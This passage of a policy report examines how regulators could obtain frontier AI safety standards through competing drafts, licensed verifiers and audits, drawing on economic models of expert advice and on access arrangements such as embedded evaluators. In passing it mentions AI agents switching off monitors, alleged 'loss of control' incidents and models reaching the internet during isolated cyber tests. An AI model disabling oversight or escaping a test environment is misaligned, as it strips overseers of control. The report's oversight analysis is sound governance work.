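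Two other proposals do rely on competition. The AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets, in which governments would license private regulators and hold them accountable for safety, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. In the family of proposals that grew out of such ideas, the state sets the outcomes it wants and the private bodies work out how to achieve them.

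*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which government authorises several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that opts in and meets a body's standard gains protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and how they verify compliance. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He takes no position on which approach is best, because he wants to try several at once.

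That supports testing rival standards, and it goes further than a contest between drafts in one respect, because private bodies would use their methods on working systems year after year, whereas an agency would judge drafts mostly on paper. Fees would also pay for the work. The problem is who chooses between the standards.

In a market for oversight, developers choose which licensed private body reviews them. A developer in a hurry may prefer a body that asks for two weeks of tests to one that asks for eight, so the stricter body can lose customers even if it keeps its licence. When authors compete for a regulator's approval instead, the winning draft binds every developer, so none of them can switch to a weaker one.

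Authors competing for a regulator's approval may write what they think officials already believe. Public criteria and tests make this flattery less useful, though they probably don't eliminate it.

### Who hires the licensed verifiers

An essay in AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which would give those organisations a financial reason to be lenient. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money.

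The FRONTIER Act is the main federal attempt at licensing. It would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate. At least every six months, it would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold an unfavorable report.

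Supporters answer the conflict-of-interest charge by pointing to the government's control over licences. Fathom, a non-profit that turned Ball's idea into model legislation, says the bill holds developers and verifiers to one public standard and lets the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, adds that licensing uses specialists' expertise and competitive incentives while Commerce decides who qualifies. Ball held posts at both organisations when he wrote his paper.

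The bill's text supports part of this reply. Applicants must show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier loses its licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and the developer failed to act. Commerce could make that finding before a disaster, but it would need enough technical staff to notice a lenient verifier. ARI would go further by limiting how much of a verifier's income can come from one developer and eventually having the government assign a second verifier in each area of risk.

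The public standard that Fathom praises is also very broad. Safeguards are acceptable under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would decide much of how to measure both, because they propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply for a licence. They would in effect write a good part of the working standard, and each developer would then choose among the verifiers.

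Commerce could use those applications for something closer to a contest, since it would have several complete methods for the same task from separate organisations. But the bill requires it to judge only whether each plan is adequate, so Commerce could license all of them without comparing any two. Commerce would also set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks through notice and comment. The topics the bill lists mostly concern what a framework has to explain, which may be why Hashim and colleagues concluded that the bill creates no binding federal safety standards.

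The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill's lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December. The bill was still a proposal on 2 December, when *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on a debate about it.

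The text may also change. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. On 19 November the other lead sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text had not appeared. State legislatures are among the few bodies that write complete alternatives to a federal rule, so the original clause would have removed a source of rival drafts.

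### What California enacted

The legislative record shows that California's SB 813, another licensing bill, passed, although AI Frontiers says that it failed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes, dated 9 September, and the final text at GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the same date for the governor's approval. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill.

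The liability shield was the part that failed. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model then hurt someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators removed both provisions. The law now does not require companies to hire a verifier, and an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the outcome.

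A procedure for recognising verifiers remains. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for verifiers and decide what they have to submit, including their proposed benchmarks and methods. It must also convene working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a public registry of AI auditors.

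The agency could ask applicants to run their methods on the same cases and publish the differences. The law doesn't require this, but it would be an easy way to find out whether officials learn anything useful from the comparison. The verifiers may take market-rate fees from the companies they assess, so most of them would not qualify as independent authors of a standard.

### Cost, delay, expertise and agendas

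A contest looks inexpensive compared with what the companies spend. In a hypothetical contest, a regulator might pay for three drafts at $2 million each and spend $4 million testing them. The $10 million total would be a thousandth of the AI spending at which the FRONTIER Act's verification duty applies to a developer. Officials' time is probably the tighter limit. A new office with a few technical staff could not run contests on every subject, and would do better to save them for clauses where a bad definition could hide a serious hazard.

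Delay is a more serious worry. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to write its minimum requirements for frameworks, which leaves little time to call for drafts, receive several and test them. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, said in the December debate, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He was arguing against a three-year limit on state laws, but the same objection would apply to a standard that took three years to choose.

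A regulator could adopt the developer's draft as a temporary standard with a fixed end date while it tests rival drafts. Companies might then build their procedures around the temporary text and call every alternative disruptive. Emergency powers would make a slower process safer. ARI proposes letting senior officials halt a dangerous activity immediately, under an order that lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

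The shortage of outside expertise is harder to answer. ARI itself says that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists yet, and most of the people who could write a good standard are the same people who could staff a verifier. Requiring independence shrinks the group further. Even SaferAI has helped a developer write its framework, and METR's head may end up advising the companies' planned standards body. If the only available rival author knows much less than the developer, the rival draft may include requirements nobody can meet, and the developer's draft will win easily whether or not it is good.

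The EU's independent chairs produced a detailed code, so some independent authors can do this work. Public grants for drafting might increase their number, since researchers who could live on the grants would need the companies' business less. For the first few years, though, a regulator would be wise to hold contests on subjects such as incident reporting, where experience from other industries helps, and to rely more on developers for tests that require deep knowledge of a model's internals.

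Outside authors will also have agendas, even if they take no money from the companies. A group that wants AI development to stop could write a standard that no company can meet, and a group that dislikes all regulation could write one that requires almost nothing. An entrant might also submit an extreme draft to make an ally's look moderate.

Developers have agendas too, and in single-draft review theirs may be the only one that shapes the standard. A contest at least gives each author a reason to expose weak clauses in the other drafts, and common tests would show when a standard is impossible to meet. Disclosure of funding would help officials spot allied entries. But all the drafts could still miss the same problem. A safety group and a large developer, for instance, might both ignore the burden on smaller companies, and the office would see no disagreement to investigate. It would need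 to choose entrants with different interests and keep asking what all of them had left out.

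## Whether competition draws out what the developer knows

A regulator that holds a contest hopes the developer will reveal more of what it knows when it faces rivals than it would alone. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied versions of this problem with small mathematical models in which a decision-maker takes advice from people with a stake in the decision. They mostly had legislatures and courts in mind, and nobody built the models below for AI. How well the results apply here depends largely on how well the models' assumptions fit a handful of AI companies and the few outsiders who could write a rival draft.

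### A developer that knows the answer and drafts too low

The following example is this report's own, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose a safety standard has a single feature, its strictness, on a scale from 0 to 1. One level is right, and before taking advice the regulator thinks every level is equally likely to be the right one. If the regulator sets the level at *x* and the right level is *θ*, the loss is (*x* − *θ*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

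A regulator with no advice does best to pick 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The developer knows the right level exactly but drafts 0.2 too low, because strict rules cost it money. Adopting that draft as written always gives a loss of 0.04, less than half the expected loss from guessing, so a regulator can gain from listening to an expert it knows is biased.

The regulator can't reliably do better still by adding 0.2 to whatever the developer writes, because a developer that expects the correction will draft 0.4 too low, a regulator that catches on will add 0.4, and so on. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled this kind of problem. In their model the adviser knows the truth and can claim anything without proof or penalty. The decision-maker knows which way the adviser leans and by how much, and can use the advice however it likes. They found that such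 an adviser can credibly convey only a rough range in which the truth lies. As *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) summarises the result, communication improves as the two sides' interests get closer, because the ranges become narrower.

With a bias of 0.2, the developer can in effect report only whether the right level is above or below 0.9, and the regulator picks the middle of the reported range, 0.95 or 0.45. If the right level is exactly 0.9, the developer would like 0.7, which is equally far from both. It prefers 0.45 if the right level is lower and 0.95 if it is higher, so it has no reason to misreport. The regulator's expected loss is (0.9³ + 0.1³)/12, or about 0.061. If the bias reaches 0.25, the regulator learns nothing from the developer's report.

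So the regulator can achieve the loss of 0.04 only if it can commit to accepting the developer's text. In this model, the power to amend that text makes the developer's advice less informative and raises the loss by half, although supporters of the developer's draft cite that power as a reassurance. Misleading the regulator is somewhat riskier in practice than in the model, because a company that does so may face penalties.

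### Taking the draft whole or amending it

*Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel, 1987) examines why the US House of Representatives sometimes gives up its right to amend a committee's bill. In the model, the committee can spend resources to learn exactly what a policy would do, but the full House can't. The House knows the committee's bias. Under one procedure, the House may amend the bill freely. Under the other, it must either accept the bill unchanged or keep the existing policy.

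If the House can amend the committee's proposal, the committee conveys its information only in coarse categories, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. If the House can only accept or reject the proposal, the committee can get some of what it wants, so it has less reason to disguise what it knows. With a bias of 0.1 and the existing policy at the midpoint, Gilligan and Krehbiel's formulas give an expected loss of 0.031 when the House can amend freely and 0.015 when it can only accept or reject.

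The procedure also affects how much the drafter learns before drafting. In the same example, expertise is worth about 0.053 to the committee if the House can amend and about 0.088 if it can't, in the same units as the loss. This is an argument for the developer's draft, because a company that expects officials to rewrite its text has less reason to study a hazard first. In their frameworks, companies already commit to very little searching for new kinds of risk.

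The advantage of accept-or-reject shrinks as the bias grows, and under the 1987 formulas free amendment does better once the bias passes about 0.16. A later paper, *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, disputes that limit and finds that when advisers are like-minded, accept-or-reject does better however far their preferences are from the decision-maker's. When the advisers' preferences are opposed, free amendment can bring out everything they know, which accept-or-reject never does.

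A regulator that hears only from developers may therefore gain by giving up its power to amend their drafts, while one that receives drafts from opposed camps should keep that power. This supports letting officials merge drafts, but the argument assumes that both camps know the facts.

### How good the outside drafts have to be

Outside authors in the illustration are unbiased but less accurate. Each one's draft has an error variance of 0.0625, or a typical error of 0.25. If the regulator adopts one such draft as written, the loss is 0.0625, which is higher than with the developer's draft. If it averages two outside drafts whose errors are independent, some of the errors cancel and the loss halves to 0.031, which is lower than with the developer's draft.

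Independence is a strong assumption. Outside authors read the same published papers, use the same public benchmarks and lack the same internal logs, and some of them used to work at the same companies. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the average of *n* drafts has an expected loss of

0.0625 × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Adding drafts shrinks only the second part. With a correlation of 0.7, the loss is 0.053 with two drafts and 0.046 with ten, and it stays at or above 0.044 however many the regulator adds.

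| What the regulator adopts | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The midpoint, without advice | 0.083 |
| One outside draft | 0.0625 |
| Its own choice after the developer's coarse advice | 0.061 |
| Average of two outside drafts, errors correlated at 0.7 | 0.053 |
| Average of very many outside drafts, errors correlated at 0.7 | 0.044 |
| The developer's draft, 0.2 too low | 0.040 |
| Average of two outside drafts, independent errors | 0.031 |

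Whether rival drafts or the developer's draft is better depends on the developer's bias, the outsiders' accuracy and how independent the outsiders' errors are, and small changes in any of these can reverse the ranking. A developer that drafts 0.3 too low has a squared error of 0.09, which is worse than guessing. Two outside drafts beat a developer with a squared error of 0.04 only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.28, and above 0.64 no number of outside drafts is enough. Nobody seems to have measured any of these quantities for AI safety standards.

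Another draft adds less when its author tends to make the same mistakes as the others, so a regulator that can afford two outside authors might do better with a reactor-safety engineer and a machine-learning researcher than with two machine-learning researchers, even if the engineer knows less about AI. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Park and Squintani, 2024) similarly treats a leader's choice of one or two advisers as a balance between political alignment, competence and diverse perspectives.

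The table also assumes that the regulator adopts a text, or an average, without using its own judgment. A regulator that knew how noisy a single outside draft was could move that draft part of the way towards 0.5 and cut the loss to about 0.036. This would also beat the developer's draft, but the regulator would need a starting view it could trust.

Averaging the developer's draft equally with one outside draft looks better still. The loss is only 0.026, because the developer's draft adds precision and the outside draft dilutes the developer's bias. But a developer that expects this averaging will draft 0.4 too low instead of 0.2, and the loss rises to 0.056. The exaggeration cancels the gain, much as it does when officials split the difference between two reporting deadlines.

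Averaging is a simplification anyway, because officials can average deadlines of 15 days and 3 days but not a definition of "incident" that covers internal systems and one that doesn't. *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, by Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb, comes closer to a choice between texts. In its model, a decision-maker who can't do the task must pick one of two biased and imperfectly informed experts, who propose actions at the same time. The experts may exaggerate their biases, yet adding a second expert can still help the decision-maker, even if both have the same bias. So a contest between two developers' drafts might be useful, though it would be a poor substitute for one that included an independent author.

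### Evidence that a rival can check

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser can say anything. Many facts behind a safety standard are easier to check. For example, a log shows whether an AI agent switched off a monitor. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) assumes that the parties can hide evidence but can't fake it.

A sceptical regulator, which assumes the worst when evidence is missing, can learn a lot from only one informed party. A developer whose tests justify a lax level of 0.1 will publish them. The regulator then knows that a silent developer's level is higher than 0.1, so a developer at 0.2 also gains by publishing. The same reasoning applies at each higher level, until the regulator can infer the worst result from silence. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker reasons this way and knows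 both the relevant variables and what the informed party wants.

This reasoning fails if the regulator can't tell whether the evidence exists. A silent developer may have alarming results, or it may never have run the test. The FAA could infer nothing from Boeing's silence about its simulator test of MCAS, because the agency did not know the test had happened. An AI regulator would often not know which tests a company had run internally.

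When rivals have opposing interests, the outcome depends less on the regulator's skill. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition, everything is disclosed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. In a dispute over early incident reports, a developer would publish any evidence that most were false alarms, and a safety group would publish any evidence that most were real. An official who took every document at face value would still see whichever evidence existed.

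But both sides need to have the evidence. *Decision Rules and Information Provision* (Iossa and Palumbo, 2002) describes the result as one about two perfectly informed parties, and a safety group without the developer's logs is not perfectly informed. The group can point out that the developer has published no false-alarm rate, which may prompt a sceptical official to ask for one, but it can't supply the number.

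Another developer would be well informed but would usually want similar rules. OpenAI and Google both know how often their monitoring raises false alarms, but both would probably like a lenient reporting rule, so neither has much reason to publish a fact that hurts them equally. They might disagree on a single clause, for example if one company had already run an expensive test and wanted its competitors to have to pay for one too.

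Milgrom and Roberts themselves warn that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. In their 1985 working paper, they add that in some settings both competition and scepticism are needed.

### Who has to prove the point

Suppose a developer and an outside author disagree about whether developers should be required to cover near misses in incident reports, and the regulator thinks either could be right. The developer has an 80% chance of holding proof that the requirement is unnecessary if that is true, while the outside author has only a 20% chance of holding proof that it is necessary if that is true. Each shows the regulator only the evidence that helps its own case. These numbers are also invented.

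When neither side proves its case, the regulator should decide against the developer. A developer that is right could prove it four times out of five, so a lack of proof suggests it is wrong. The outside author's lack of proof is only weak evidence against it, because it would lack proof four times out of five even if it was right. Under this rule the regulator errs only when the developer is right but has no proof, which happens in 10% of disputes. If the outside author had to prove its case instead, the regulator would err in 40%.

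Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) builds on this logic by comparing an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Shin assumes that the arbitrator's own information is on average as good as the parties'. Hearing the parties is still strictly better in this model, because the arbitrator can decide who bears the burden of proof and so learn something even when neither side has made its case. According to Iossa and Palumbo, Shin finds that the burden should fall on the better-informed party.

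In the near-miss example, an investigator of average ability would find proof half the time and guess the rest of the time, giving an error rate of 25%. Two parties who each had a 50% chance of proof would do no better. The uneven split of 80% and 20% helps because the developer's silence becomes strong evidence against its position. Shin's 1996 working paper attributes the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before.

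The comparison depends on what "as well informed" means. An investigator that could run both parties' searches and reported everything it found would have proof 84% of the time and err in 8% of disputes, slightly less often than the contest does. In Iossa and Palumbo's model, the investigator gets two searches and each party gets one. They find that the investigator reveals more than the parties do, because the parties hide what hurts them.

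Their result changes when the official who decides may have motives of his own and the losing side can appeal. Each party then expects its opponent to have hidden something, and each has more reason to look for an abusive decision. They conclude that interested parties should supply the evidence when officials have wide discretion, and that a neutral investigator should supply it when fixed rules bind the officials. New York's office might have a good deal of discretion. No AI regulator has an investigator who could search a developer's files as well as the developer can.

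The burden-of-proof result implies that a company whose draft is under review should have to justify each clause that is looser than a serious alternative, and should lose the clause if it can't. For example, if a clause starts the reporting deadline only once the company has confirmed an incident, the company would have to show from its own records that earlier reports would mostly be false alarms. If it didn't, the regulator would adopt the earlier trigger.

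When a regulator invites comments on a developer's draft, the text tends to stand unless an outsider can show what is wrong with it. This puts the burden of proof on the people with the least information. A regulator could shift that burden to the developer without holding a contest, but it would need a stricter text to adopt if the developer failed to justify its draft, and a complete rival draft provides one.

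The rule works less well when nobody knows how to measure something, such as how likely a model is to deceive its developer in deployment, because the developer's failure to prove its case then shows very little. An outside author could also propose an impossible requirement and succeed because the developer can't show it is unnecessary. The fallback therefore has to pass some test of its own before it can win by default.

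### Why two advocates may search harder

The models of evidence so far assume the parties already have their information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will gather it. In Beniers and colleagues' account of the model, there may be evidence for a change in one direction, evidence for a change in the other, both or neither. The decision-maker can't verify the effort that goes into searching or write a contract that pays for evidence, so it can only tie pay to the final decision.

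A single neutral investigator then has little incentive to look for evidence on both sides. If it finds evidence for each, the findings cancel out and the decision-maker leaves things as they are, as if the investigator had found nothing. Once it has evidence for one side, finding evidence for the other would only endanger its reward. Two advocates don't have this problem, because each gains only from evidence for its own side.

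Paying one investigator to search both sides can cost much more than paying two advocates to search one side each. Suppose each search costs $100,000 and has a 40% chance of success, and the regulator pays only when the evidence leads it to change the rule. To get one investigator to do both searches, the regulator must offer $1.25 million if the rule changes, so it expects to pay $600,000 for work that costs $200,000. Two advocates, each paid about $417,000 when its own side wins, would together cost $200,000 on average. If each search had a 50% or higher chance of success, no reward tied to the decision would lead a single investigator to do both.

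Developers already search for reasons to relax a rule, since they profit from a lenient one. The process lacks an advocate who gains by finding reasons to tighten it. A flat public grant would cover an independent author's costs, but in this model it gives the author no reason to search hard once it is paid. A prize for clauses that the regulator adopts would give a stronger incentive to search, but also a stronger temptation to exaggerate. Concern for their reputations might also give authors some incentive to search, but the model leaves this out.

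The argument also weakens if the regulator can judge the research itself, since it could then pay for good work. A regulator can probably recognise a careful study of incident logs, but would find it much harder to tell whether an investigator who reports no evidence of a hidden hazard has looked properly.

Beniers and colleagues also found that the timing of the searches matters. If two advocates search at the same time and one finds something early, the other may give up, so the decision-maker has to pay extra to keep both going. Having them search one after the other costs less, because the second advocate's reward can depend on what the first one found, but it takes longer or gathers less information. A regulator that wanted to save money could get the developer's draft first and then pay an outside author to write an alternative, though the outsider would have to avoid copying the developer's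 vocabulary.

### Misleading evidence and hostile questions

Competing drafters can also spend money making a weak case look strong. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models two opposed parties who both know the correct figure, such as the damages one owes the other. Each can present a distorted figure, at a fixed cost plus an amount that rises with the square of the distortion. The arbiter knows their motives and discounts what they say.

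In the model, a party exaggerates by one unit when the arbiter summons it alone. When the arbiter summons both parties, each exaggerates by half a unit, because its report gets only half the weight and exaggerating further would cost more than it gained. The arbiter works out the truth in either case, so the loss is the money the parties waste on distortion and presentation. Hearing both is cheaper overall only if the fixed cost of presenting a case is low. Complete drafts of a safety standard are expensive to write, which counts against calling for them on minor matters.

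If the parties decide for themselves whether to testify, at most one does. Neither speaks when the truth is close to what the arbiter already believed, and otherwise the party with the stronger case does. This saves money but leads to some mistakes. Emons and Fluet find that voluntary testimony can be better when accuracy matters moderately, but that an arbiter who cares very much about accuracy does better to require testimony. Accuracy presumably matters that much for standards meant to prevent catastrophes, so a regulator that followed the model would commission drafts on the most dangerous questions instead of waiting to see who comments.

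Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, also considers waste, comparing systems in which the litigants gather the evidence with systems in which the judge does. He finds that litigants spend less when the judge relies more on the court's own evidence and examines theirs more closely. An AI regulator that ran its own tests on each draft could similarly expect the competitors to spend less. Without such tests, the contest might favor the side with the most lawyers.

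A contest would also let authors attack each other's evidence. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, show how this can backfire. In their model, the parties spend resources looking for evidence and can withhold it but not invent it. After one party testifies, the other may question it to suggest that it is hiding evidence. The questioning exposes some dishonest parties but also makes some honest ones look deceitful.

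If the accused party can't reply, cross-examination shifts some mistakes from one side to the other without reducing the total for a given amount of evidence. Both sides then search less for evidence, because good evidence is less likely to win, and decisions get worse overall. If the party can reply, cross-examination reduces mistakes for a given amount of evidence, but both sides still have less reason to search than they would without it. Fluet and Lanzi leave open which effect is larger.

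In a contest over incident reporting, a developer might honestly publish its false-alarm rate for the past year. A rival could ask why the figures start in January and lead officials to think the company had hidden bad results from December, when it had installed its monitoring system at the new year. A right of reply would let the developer explain this. Questions from the regulator's staff could also bring out the explanation, since Fluet and Lanzi treat examination by the court as a possible substitute. The protection has to cover outside authors too, because a large company can raise doubts about a university team's methods faster than the team can answer them.

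### Rivals who start far behind

The strongest results in favour of competition assume well-informed rivals, and for frontier AI that assumption looks weakest on technical questions about a system's internals. The economic models also assume that everyone knows which facts are possible and is unsure only which are true. If nobody has imagined a kind of failure, no burden of proof would reveal it.

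In some models, even a weaker rival can be useful. *Competitive Policy Development* (2015) considers factions that disagree on ideology but share some aims, and that invest in improving their own proposals. The improvements can't be separated from the proposal, so a decision-maker who wants them must also accept the faction's ideology. A developer has similar leverage over a regulator when its draft is the only workable one. Competition reduces that leverage and forces each faction to offer a proposal that is better for the decision-maker. The effect is strongest when the factions' ideologies are far apart, because each then cares more about winning.

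*Competitive Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2013) looks at very unequal contests, where one side almost always wins but the decision-maker still benefits from the threat of competition. An AI developer might likewise write a better draft because an independent author could expose the flaws in a bad one. But the threat has to be credible, and the developer wouldn't worry much about an author whose standards no company could follow.

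If this holds for AI, a regulator should compare what the developer submits when it has a rival with what it offered when its draft was the only one. The regulator would learn more from that than from how often the independent author wins.

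## How outside drafters could get access to technical information

To write a standard that companies could follow, an outside author needs to know what developers' tests found, what incidents and near misses they recorded, what each safeguard costs, and what their next models will probably be able to do. Developers mostly keep this information to themselves.

### What an outsider lacks

Outside drafters can get some test results themselves by testing released models. They would still need to know which tests the developer ran, how it ran them and what it found. The developer could publish most of this and let drafters read in confidence any details that would help an attacker, such as the prompts that got a model to help with a weapon.

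Outside tests can't replace a developer's incident records. A tester can provoke a model into switching off a monitor, but can't find out how often that has happened inside the company or how long staff took to notice. A developer could publish yearly incident counts and show drafters the logs in confidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The number is an allegation, but a drafter who relied on news reports would have known of only a few of these incidents.

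A safeguard takes staff time and computing power, may delay a release, and may make the model refuse harmless requests. Outsiders can count those refusals once the model is released. For the rest, they depend on figures from the company, which has reason to inflate them, so someone has to check the figures against its accounts. The public would need to see only broad ranges.

Plans for future models must stay confidential because competitors would profit from them. But a standard takes months to write, and a drafter who knows only the released models may be writing for systems the company has already replaced in its own work. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

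With a developer's draft, the regulator gets some of this knowledge immediately and for free, but the company chooses what to include. A clause that requires weekly tests may reflect experience that daily tests add nothing, or a wish to save money, and the regulator can't tell which from the text. With rival drafts, someone has to compel the developer to share what it knows, offer it something in return, or reproduce the information without its help.

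### Legal requests for information

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information that month. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, so he probably saw some of the requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, the day Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed them, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. The other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

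It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding and says ignoring one can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq also explains that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine.

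The Commission can ask for whatever it needs to check compliance with the Act, which should include test results and records of serious incidents but probably not what a safeguard costs or what a company plans to release next year. Huxiu argues that the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, which may leave out models still in development, like the one in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them, but Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes those briefings as voluntary.

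The main problem for an outside author is that the answers go to the AI Office. Each request has to state its legal basis and purpose, so an official who wanted to pass the answers to a university team writing a rival draft might need separate authority. The replies are also likely to be narrow, since Mondaq advises companies to review every answer thoroughly before sending it. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

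### Government testing and traded access

In the United States, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, which outside researchers usually can't get. Testing these versions can show capabilities that the full safeguards would block.

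These agreements give a drafter limited information, despite the number of evaluations. They concentrate on national security, and some testing can take place in classified settings, where an outside drafter would need clearance. NIST mentions neither incident logs nor the cost of safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's own arrangements as voluntary, so a company could presumably withdraw if it disliked how officials used the results.

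Outside drafters might get around the confidentiality problem by querying data they can't see. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the centre began working in March with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential. A method like this might let a drafter ask what share of last year's alarms were false and receive only the percentage. Someone would still have to check that the company had included all its alarms in the data.

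Developers sometimes trade access with each other. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. A university group has no model to offer in return, but a regulator could bargain on its behalf, for example by exempting a company from a routine inspection if it opens its logs to the group.

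An outside drafter can try to reproduce a developer's results without its help, but any differences are hard to interpret. OpenAI points out that the software around a model affects how it uses tools and recovers from mistakes, so two testers may get different results only because their setups differ. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much beyond the specific settings of a test. Outside testing can also cause incidents. OpenAI disclosed that its models had accessed the public internet during outside cyber tests with weakened safeguards, including a test that the security company Irregular had meant to isolate.

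### Auditors who see confidential material

An auditor can examine confidential information and publish a conclusion. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. They define four levels of audit. The first matches the best current practice. The second relies less on the company's own statements, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An audit at the fourth level could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

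Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to gain from more auditing. But parts of the proposal already work on a small scale. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report for Anthropic in 2025, the company gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

An audit may still leave out what a drafter needs. For example, it might conclude that a developer's monitoring works as the company claims without reporting how long each alarm took to resolve, which a drafter would want to know when choosing a reporting deadline. A regulator could add such questions to the audit's scope. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 would be an obvious place to start, if state law allows the extra questions.

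### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and some have begun. Anthropic named the first, Accenture's AI business Faculty, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish its results.

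OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce planned to start a six-week pilot in early December. It will see at least one internal-only model, selected evaluations and many transcripts, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this is not "employee-like" access. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work look more like consulting.

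Critics say OpenAI has given less access than its chief executive promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If Apollo's team is contacted by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, it must tell the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

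The evaluators can publish conclusions more easily than evidence. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models at all. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both evaluators are allowed to explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Anthropic told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but keeps a right to approve reports from new ones (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

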